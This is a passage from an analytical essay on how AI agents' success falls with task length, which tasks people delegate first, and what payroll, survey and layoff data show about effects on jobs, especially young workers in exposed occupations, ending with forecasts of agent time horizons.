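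|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months. The table gives a rough slope if we assume that a typical task in the second row is twice as long as one in the first. In October, the log-odds of success fell from −0.16 for the shorter tasks to −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 for one doubling. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the slope is about −1.5. The March figures give −2.3. Both are far steeper than the −0.27 in the MIT survey and close to METR's slopes for individual agents, even though people wanted these tasks done. But the estimate uses only two bands of task length, both from AI research, so it doesn't show how steep the curve is for bookkeeping.

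By October, agents were doing better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so some of the rise may come from better task selection rather than better agents.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes gives no typical task length for either, so the gap could reflect length rather than the kind of work. On October's slope, length alone would explain it if the coding tasks were about 40 times as long, for example nearly seven hours against ten minutes. A difference that large is possible, since monitoring could consist of many quick checks.

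OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Agents also needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Researchers were evidently willing to delegate long tasks before agents could finish them alone.

Anthropic's figures suggest the same. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need, so long tasks count for more. However, the 26% measures something quite different from OpenAI's 46%, because "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and some of the ratings come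 from Claude itself.

### How long the delegated tasks are

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports the shares reached by June.

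| Longest task a user delegated | Share of individual Codex users |
|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | 80.6% |
| More than 1 hour | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 25.6% |

A model estimated the task lengths, using a random sample of 0.1% of individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries.

The figures appear to fit the prediction that people delegate short tasks first and day-long tasks later, but they count users rather than tasks, and a user who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one. If 1% of all requests are for tasks of more than eight hours, a user who sends three requests has a 3% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³), while a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use could therefore produce nearly the whole increase without any change in the mix of tasks. The monthly share of requests in each length band would be a better test.

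Users delegate tasks of a given length before agents can complete them reliably. In one of Naam's comparisons, a METR-style projection of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon for 80% success, which makes the internal horizon about 12 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were delegating tasks 20 or 30 times that long.

### When delegating saves time

Simple arithmetic shows why that can be sensible. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, and an agent succeeds with probability *p*. Giving the agent instructions takes *s* minutes and checking its work takes *c*. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task from scratch, the expected time is *s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*. The saving is therefore:

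*T* − (*s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*) = *pT* − *s* − *c*

The next table applies this to a bookkeeper. The success rates come from Claude Opus 4.6's curve on software tasks, and the times for instructions and checking are invented.

| Task length | Success | Instructions | Checking | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 1 minute | 1 minute | None |
| 2 hours | 74% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 59 minutes |
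| 12 hours | 50% | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The agent is most reliable on the two-minute task, but the bookkeeper gains nothing by delegating it. She gains most by delegating the task that the agent fails half the time. People who decide one task at a time therefore have a reason to hand over long tasks first, which is the opposite of the order predicted from success rates. This may partly explain why so many people still do short tasks, such as writing emails, themselves.

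A firm that automates a whole process can connect an agent to its ledger once, so nobody has to write instructions for each invoice. If a clerk then checks only one invoice in 20, checking takes an average of three seconds per invoice, and the firm saves nearly two minutes on each. Short, repetitive tasks then become the obvious place to start. But an agent that gets 97% right will make about 15 mistakes in 500 invoices, and the clerk will miss about 14 of them. Recording a box of envelopes under the wrong heading does little harm, but paying the wrong supplier might do a lot.

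### How much people leave to the agent

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, rates Claude's autonomy, meaning how much of the decision-making users leave to it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy is among the highest for apps, websites, games and presentations, and lowest for calculations, translations and answers to questions. Across types of output, it rises with the amount of text Claude processes and generates (correlation 0.68), so people seem to leave more decisions to Claude on bigger jobs.

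That is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. The scale measures discretion rather than automation, so a low score doesn't mean that a person did the work. A translation scores low even when Claude translates every word, because the original text largely determines the result. An agent that coded 500 invoices by a fixed rule would also score low, although it had automated the task completely.

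The index also compares products, which is more useful because the tasks are similar. A typical article takes 13 exchanges in chat or the Cowork app but a single prompt in Claude Code, although the requests are much alike. Users left more to Claude in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output shown, and the average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more on the same tasks. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models far more often, but the difference is still 0.26 points when both products run on Sonnet models.

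Length can't explain a drop from 13 exchanges to one, because switching products doesn't change how long an article is. The product might explain it, since Claude Code lets the model open files and act on them. The users might too, since someone who writes articles in a programming tool is probably unusually comfortable handing work to an agent.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

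METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. The study contrasts this with Claude Code's turns, only one in a thousand of which ran longer than about 42 minutes. But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. There may well be a gap between what agents can do and what they are used for, but we can't tell its size by comparing these two figures.

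### Access to files and systems

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the same four weeks. Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts and almost all OpenAI employees. The researchers argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, it would be similar wherever people have the same model. They think the differences suggest that adoption also depends on access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and how the output is reviewed.

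Task length can't plausibly explain a gap of that size either. A lawyer at OpenAI presumably drafts contracts of about the same length as a lawyer elsewhere does, yet the median OpenAI employee in a legal role produced 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's staff also differ from other workers in having no usage limits, knowing the models well, and having colleagues who can show them what works. The comparison therefore shows that circumstances matter a great deal, but not how much of the difference comes from access.

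Access to financial records may determine whether an agent can do a bookkeeper's work. An agent that can't open the ledger or the bank feed can't reconcile anything, however short the task, unless the bookkeeper pastes in the transactions.

### What went first

Software was the first kind of work that people delegated to agents on a large scale, and it still accounts for the largest share of Codex tasks. Johnston and colleagues describe it as a field where AI output is "comparatively easy to verify", but checking that output still takes work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports on eight cases in which agents updated old scientific code and much of the effort moved from writing the code to verifying results.

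Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of agents' output, and people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The Rundown AI describes a similar division of work at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

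The engineer's decision might take five minutes, much less than the repair, so a ranking by length would place the decision ahead of the repair for automation. Work is divided the same way in a bookkeeper's office when an agent prepares a batch of payments and a manager approves it in ten seconds.

The best-known reversals are in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and resolving the average enquiry in under two minutes, down from 11. In 2025, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot and announced 45 job cuts, then reversed them and admitted that it had misjudged whether it still needed the staff. Both companies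 automated short tasks early, as predicted. But a fast reply isn't necessarily a good one, and a customer who gets a wrong answer may just give up.

The table sets these cases against the competing explanations. Most of the entries are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Work | Length | Can someone check it? | Cost of a mistake | Access the agent needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
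| Writing and fixing code | Minutes to days | Tests catch many errors | Low before release | Code files | Delegated early and heavily |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Often short | The experiment runs or it doesn't | Low | Internal systems | Delegated early |
| Customer enquiries | About 11 minutes | Not easily | Usually low | Customer records | Delegated early, partly reversed |
| Approving a deployment | Minutes | Often only after release | High | Test results | People kept it |
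| Setting research priorities | Unclear | Perhaps months later | High | Knowledge of the whole organisation | People kept it |

Task length wrongly places approving a deployment among the first tasks to be automated, and it doesn't explain why people delegate day-long coding jobs so early. Ease of checking predicts the order better but doesn't fit customer enquiries. The severity of a mistake fits every row, but it can't explain why coding was delegated before other low-stakes work. The best single explanation combines ease of checking with severity. Organisations first delegate work in which a mistake would do little harm or is likely to be caught before it does any.

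Access helps explain why some organisations delegate much more to agents than others do, and task length helps explain how much guidance an agent needs once it has the task. If this is right, invoice matching should be automated before payment approval, even though approving a payment is quicker.

This judgement is tentative because anyone who fills in such a table already knows what happened. The table can therefore suggest an explanation but can't test one. Software is also a poor case for separating the explanations, because its output is easy to check, its mistakes are usually reversible, its files are already digital, and the people who build agents are programmers. Models have also had more useful feedback in training on code than on most office work. A proper test would have people rate a firm's tasks for length, ease of checking, seriousness of mistakes and ease of access before the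 firm introduces agents, then record the order in which the firm hands those tasks over.

### Why one vendor's users aren't the economy

Computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30% of the approximately 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey, but they hold only 4% of US jobs. Their share of the survey was about the same as their share of Claude usage. Managers were 23% of respondents and 7% of the workforce. Transport, food preparation and construction workers were under-represented.

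Overrepresenting one occupation can distort even a simple average. Suppose users in computing delegate 50% of their long tasks to agents and everyone else delegates 5%. If computing makes up 30% of the vendor's sample, the average is 18.5%. If computing is instead weighted at 4%, its actual share of US jobs, the average is 6.8%. The makeup of the sample alone makes the vendor's figure nearly three times too high.

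Reweighting by occupation would correct that error but not all of them. A bookkeeper who pays for Claude probably isn't a typical bookkeeper. Heavy users also contribute more sessions, and Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A session's task also doesn't reliably identify the user's job. Managers were 23% of the survey's respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so many managers were evidently using Claude for other work. Counting sessions by task would therefore give a much lower estimate of managers' AI use than counting users by job.

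The mix of users also changes quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among those with business accounts. Over the same period, OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan. If newcomers bring shorter tasks, the average length of delegated tasks could fall even while every existing user delegates longer ones.

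One vendor's records also omit the work its customers do with other vendors' agents. A company might use Claude Code for programming and buy an invoice-processing agent from its accounting software supplier. Anthropic's data would include only the programming, so the company would seem to have automated its long tasks first, even though it had also handed thousands of two-minute accounting tasks to the other agent.

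## Checking the ranking against employment data

When an agent takes over part of a job, the employer can cut staff or give the same staff other work. The choice depends partly on whether the agent automates most of the job's tasks or only a few.

### Broad and concentrated exposure

Suppose a clerk spends two hours a day on each of four tasks, and each software upgrade halves the time the clerk spends on one task. The firm can buy one upgrade for each task or four for a single task.

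| Task | Before | One upgrade for each task | Four upgrades for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding invoices | 2 hours | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes |
| Chasing payments | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Answering queries | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Reconciling accounts | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 8 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours 7.5 minutes |

Both cases average one upgrade per task. But if sales stay the same, the firm needs 50% less of the clerk's time in the first case and only 23% less in the second, because software can't save more than the two hours a task originally took. To keep every clerk fully employed, sales would have to double in the first case and rise by 31% in the second.

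In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested this idea on US firms. They used résumés to find the employees who build each firm's AI applications, then matched those applications to O*NET tasks. If an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. If its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, its share rose by about 7.5%. Adding the two effects gives a fall of about 7% for an occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures.

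These estimates are more likely to be causal than most in this field. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so to estimate the effect of adoption, the study used differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each firm already recruited. The overall effects were modest, partly because firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people. But the data end in 2023 and mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT.

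The pattern is also much older than AI. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compared patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks from 1850 to 2010. Employment fell in occupations with high average exposure to new technology, but it fell less where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The exception was 1880 to 1920, when the census often changed how it defined occupations. Automatic switching, for example, replaced telephone operators because it did nearly all of their work, while a tool that files economists' expense reports leaves them more time for the rest of their job.

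Task length could affect how broad a job's exposure is. If agents' success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, agents can do nearly all of an accounts payable clerk's tasks but only the shorter ones in a full-charge bookkeeper's job. The clerk's exposure is then broad and the bookkeeper's is concentrated, which strengthens the case that the clerk's job will shrink first. If success rates fall as gradually as they do in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, exposure is broad in both jobs and the bookkeeper loses most of this advantage.

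### Who gains and who loses pay

Even if employment holds steady, people in the same occupation can fare very differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who have to do all the tasks in their job but are better at some than others. When software takes over one task, they spend more time on the rest.

To estimate people's skills, Freund and Mann grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 categories and studied job histories from a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code, which helps to separate the effects of coding and writing skill on their wage as an economist.

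They then simulated automation by language models. In office and administrative jobs, people who were especially good at processing information left and took large pay cuts. Those who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. The biggest gains went to people who moved into these jobs after automation removed the tasks that had kept them out.

These are simulated rather than observed pay changes, but they are a reason to be careful with averages. In the simulation, average pay rose in the most exposed occupations largely because different people were doing the work. The rise in bookkeepers' average real wage between 1980 and 2018 may also partly reflect who stayed in the job, so it doesn't show that a typical bookkeeper from 1980 did well.

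### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on AI and employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou's AI exposure scores. The August 2026 revision covers data through June 2026.

The employment data show no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

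For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and equity.

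The kind of AI use also matters. The researchers used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Assistive use had no clear effect on their employment growth, and it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

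### Studies that find little or no effect

In March 2026, Anthropic published its own employment study, based on a measure it calls "observed exposure". The measure counts tasks that people actually use Claude for at work, giving automated uses full weight and assisting uses half. The study uses data from the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no measured exposure.

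Unemployment in the exposed group had not risen significantly relative to the other group since ChatGPT's release. The study could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so it rules out a collapse in white-collar employment but not a slow decline.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of lost hiring, because a graduate who can't find a first job may stay in education or take a job in another field. So Anthropic also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs, and found a 14% drop for the most exposed occupations compared with 2022, with no such drop for workers over 25. The drop was barely statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the payroll data.

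Anthropic notes that Yale's Budget Lab had found no remarkable change in the economy's mix of occupations by October 2025. The payroll result also looks much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

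That is a sixth of the size, which is a serious reason to doubt that the 19% figure applies to the whole country. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026), which summarizes the revision, adds that the two sources differ mainly in health care, public administration and education, and that recent changes to the census survey's weights explain some of the difference.

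### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced junior hiring even without AI. Other possible causes are remote work, which may make new staff harder to train, and the schooling that young graduates missed during the pandemic.

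Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by adjusting for each occupation's characteristics. The next table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Relative fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 (barely significant) |
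| All three | 8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference. Occupations that are sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a February reply to critics, accepts that rates affect overall employment but argues that they are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The test isn't conclusive. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it might miss the effect of expensive borrowing on a software company.

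Over-hiring can explain part of the fall but probably not all of it. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop undid the boom, which was over by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the result, and excluding technology firms reduces it only slightly.

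Researchers still disagree about how much of the apparent effect of AI is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

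Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and this is the hardest of the adjustments to interpret. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI is good at exactly what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of the fall in junior hiring. On this evidence, AI probably explains some of the fall, but nobody knows yet how much.

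### What company announcements are worth

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 for which companies named AI as a reason, an average of about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced layoffs.

Companies have reasons to blame layoffs on AI even when it isn't the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Oxford Economics suspected some firms of presenting layoffs caused by past over-hiring as good news. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a tally of job cuts attributed to AI, but it is based on employers' stated reasons rather than an independent assessment, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

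Other companies may not disclose AI's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing mass layoff notices to tick a box if automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed in roughly the first year and none ticked it, according to the National Law Review. Companies have little to gain from telling the state labour department about automation, even if investors may like to hear that AI is saving money.

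Challenger's monthly figures are also too erratic to measure what agents can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, only 1,265 in October, and 28% of 75,321 cuts in November, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Agents' abilities did not fall and recover that sharply over those months. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and some of the announced cuts may not happen for years. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce, disclosed in November, runs to 2030.

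If the payroll study is right, layoff counts would miss most of the effect, because firms that respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates don't lay anyone off. Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That figure depends on the model but not on what companies choose to announce.

Timing could also hide displacement. Goldman found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, a sign of some weakness. But by then employers had announced 41% fewer job cuts than in the same months of 2025, and they planned more hiring (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

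### Have short-task jobs declined first?

These employment studies sort jobs by exposure scores or by how people use Claude, not by task length, so they can test the prediction only indirectly.

Official job classifications at least allow a reasonable comparison. Customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks and insurance claims clerks are classified under office and administrative support, where tasks averaged 3.2 hours in the MIT survey. Programmers and actuaries are in the computer and mathematical family, where tasks averaged 20.2 hours. If task length determines which jobs AI agents automate first, employment should fall in the first group before the second.

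| Work | Evidence on employment | Does it fit the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Goldman sees a drag from AI | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | A long decline, which official projections extend | Yes, but it began decades before agents |
| Insurance claims | Record job cuts by insurers in November 2026, with no breakdown by occupation | Unclear |
| Programming | Goldman sees a drag in some tech jobs, and unemployment among young tech workers is above the rate for tech workers overall | No |
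| Actuarial work and research | No separate figures in these studies | Unclear |

Employment in customer service and programming seems to have weakened at about the same time, even though their tasks differ greatly in length. Anthropic's ranking by observed exposure also mixes jobs with short and long tasks. Programmers come first, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers are near the top with 67%. Goldman's list of affected fields also includes marketing and graphic design, where tasks typically take longer than two minutes.

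The insurance figures don't help much in checking the ranking. Blumenfeld reports 5,711 job cuts by insurers in November, compared with 649 a year earlier, and the previous record was set during the 2008 financial crisis. Claims clerks may well be among those affected, but insurers also employ programmers, underwriters and actuaries, and the total would be the same if all the cuts fell on them.

The closest thing to a direct test for bookkeepers is the payroll study's comparison of occupations that people can't easily do from home. The more exposed ones include bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in these jobs than in the less exposed ones. This fits the prediction and the routine-work view equally well.

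Older data lean slightly the other way. Hampole and colleagues found that AI reduced employment shares most in business, financial and engineering occupations, by nearly 2% over five years. Those fields have some of the longest tasks in the MIT survey. But the AI of the 2010s was mostly software for narrow predictions rather than agents, so task length may not have limited it in the same way.

So far, the employment data don't show short-task jobs declining first, but that doesn't mean task length is irrelevant. Programming was shedding jobs added during a pandemic boom and was the first field to use agents heavily, and either could have made its decline start earlier.

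A direct test could use the same payroll data with occupations sorted by task length, adjusting for exposure and education. It would need task lengths that are comparable across occupations, which the estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't provide because their method only compares tasks within a job. The effect would also have to be fairly large to be detected. In the payroll study, the standard error on the unadjusted gap for young workers is 3.6 percentage points, so a study of similar precision could easily miss a difference of less than about 7 points.

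### Are juniors' tasks shorter, or just easier?

Task length and skill could explain the fall in junior hiring equally well. Firms often give new staff small, self-contained jobs. For example, a trainee bookkeeper codes invoices while someone senior closes the accounts. But coding invoices is also simpler than a year-end close and easier to check.

Junior workers don't always do short tasks. A trainee auditor may spend weeks testing one client's records, while the partner makes a series of ten-minute decisions about what the results mean. The partner's decisions would be easier to automate than the trainee's project if task length were the main obstacle for AI, but harder if expertise were.

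Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour an explanation based on knowledge. They classified occupations by how much they rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. The first result isn't significant after adjusting for education, though the second still holds, and neither is based on a measure of task length.

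*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers another explanation, noting that younger workers tend to concentrate on a narrower set of tasks. This could matter even if their tasks are no shorter and require no less skill. Suppose coding invoices takes up 80% of a trainee's day and 20% of a senior bookkeeper's. When an agent takes over the coding, the trainee has little else to do, but the senior can spend the time on clients. The trainee's exposure is broad, while the senior's is concentrated in a small part of the job, so the firm stops hiring trainees.

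In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30. This may be because a 29-year-old receptionist does much the same work as a 22-year-old one, whereas a 29-year-old accountant has moved on to different work. That would suggest the content of the job matters more than the worker's age, but it doesn't show whether task length, skill or variety matters most.

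Part of the effect may come from a slow job market rather than from the tasks themselves. Firms have both hired and fired less since 2022, so people who already have jobs can keep them while newcomers can't get in. Experienced workers who do lose their jobs may also struggle to find new ones. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found people displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

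O*NET can't show whether task length or difficulty better predicts cuts in junior hiring, because it gives one task list for everyone in an occupation. Accounting and law firms may already have better data in their timesheets, which record who worked on what and for how long. Researchers could use timesheets from before 2022 to compare teams whose juniors did long but simple tasks with teams whose juniors did short but difficult ones, and see which group later cut junior hiring more.

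## Estimating the pace of displacement

Employment data can't yet show how fast agents will displace workers, so forecasters have to extrapolate from what agents can do. They usually assume that agents' time horizon will keep doubling at the recent rate, and work out when it will reach the length of the work in question. They then have to guess how long firms will take to use agents for that work, which is harder.

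### What a doubling time leaves out

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* adds the release date of a model to the success–length curve:

log-odds of success = *a* + *g* × *r* + *b* log₁₀ *t*

Here *r* is the release date in years, *g* is the yearly gain in log-odds, *t* is task length and *b* is the slope. Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by |*b*| × log₁₀ 2. Newer models make up that loss at a rate of *g* a year, so the horizon doubles in:

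|*b*| × log₁₀ 2 / *g* years

The MIT survey's slope is −0.27 and its doubling time is 2.7 months, or 0.225 years. Since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301, the yearly gain is 0.27 × 0.301/0.225, or about 0.36. With a slope of −1.08, the same gain would double the horizon only every 11 months. (A gain of 0.41 fits the survey's failure rates better, probably because the doubling time comes from the best models alone and the slope from all 41. That would make it nine or ten months.)

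A short doubling time can therefore mean that models are improving quickly or only that the curve is flat.

METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or 0.3 years. Because log₁₀ 2 is also about 0.3, the two cancel and the yearly gain is about equal to the slope. The table uses the two slopes that METR's published horizons imply for individual agents.

| Tasks | Doubling time | Slope | Yearly gain in log-odds | A 60% success rate after one year |
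|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks in the MIT survey | 2.7 months | −0.27 | 0.36 | 68% |
| METR's software tasks, flatter curve | 3.6 months | −1.37 | 1.37 | 86% |
| METR's software tasks, steeper curve | 3.6 months | −2 | 2.0 | 92% |

The horizon doubles faster in the MIT survey than in METR's data, but reliability improves about four to six times more slowly. The comparison is rough because METR's slopes come from older agents than its doubling time does, and the survey's newest models date from August 2025.

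The survey's results show the same thing at its strictest standard, which requires a reply to be better than an average worker's. The horizon doubles every 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. The researchers describe progress at this standard as even faster, which is true of the horizon but not of the failure rate.

### A horizon of one working year

Suppose the best agents now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly what press accounts of the update by Kinniment and colleagues suggest. A person's working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 5.64 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028.

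The date is sensitive to what goes into it.

| Changed assumption | When the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | Summer 2028 |
| 80% success, with an 80% horizon ten times shorter | Summer 2029 |
| Doubling slows to every seven months | Early 2030 |
| The horizon in the relevant field is 100 times shorter | Summer 2030 |
| All the human times are off by a factor of 2.3 | Four months earlier or later |

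Errors in the human task times, which ErnestScribbler examined, matter least. Differences between fields matter a lot because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across valuable work, and each order of magnitude adds a year. A return to the older seven-month doubling time is also quite possible. If the recent speed-up came mainly from companies putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, it could fade once that training uses a large share of their total computing power.

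Horizons may also grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Naam found that benchmark-based horizons were 33 to 41 times longer than those inside OpenAI and Google. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by 18 or 19 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

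The same data can support very different displacement dates depending on whether a job needs 50% or 80% success. OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour research tasks are an example. If typical tasks in the two bands take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it every 19 months, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Two bands are too few to establish that the slope changed, and the 80% horizons lie well below both bands.

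### How long a horizon does a job need?

A year-long job may consist entirely of shorter tasks. Cotra observes that longer human projects seem easier to divide. Several people couldn't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project often goes faster with a written design and separate pieces. If this pattern held for projects of every length, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

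If a full-charge bookkeeper's annual work can be split into monthly closes with a review after each, an agent would need a time horizon of days rather than 2,000 hours, but it would have to succeed far more than 50% of the time.

Forecasters who use horizons have to guess what horizon automation requires, and changing that guess can move the predicted date as much as new data can. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months.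 By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and the group had started to use other measures.

The horizons are also hard to predict. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon for software tasks like METR's would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. The figure reported in November falls between the two guesses.

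### Work that tolerates few errors

The MIT researchers project success rates instead of horizons. If the trend from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 continues, by 2030 the best models will produce usable replies 88% to 97% of the time on most of the survey's text tasks, depending on task length. For replies that meet the standard of an average worker, the range is 85% to 96%. Near-perfect success at that standard might come around 2035.

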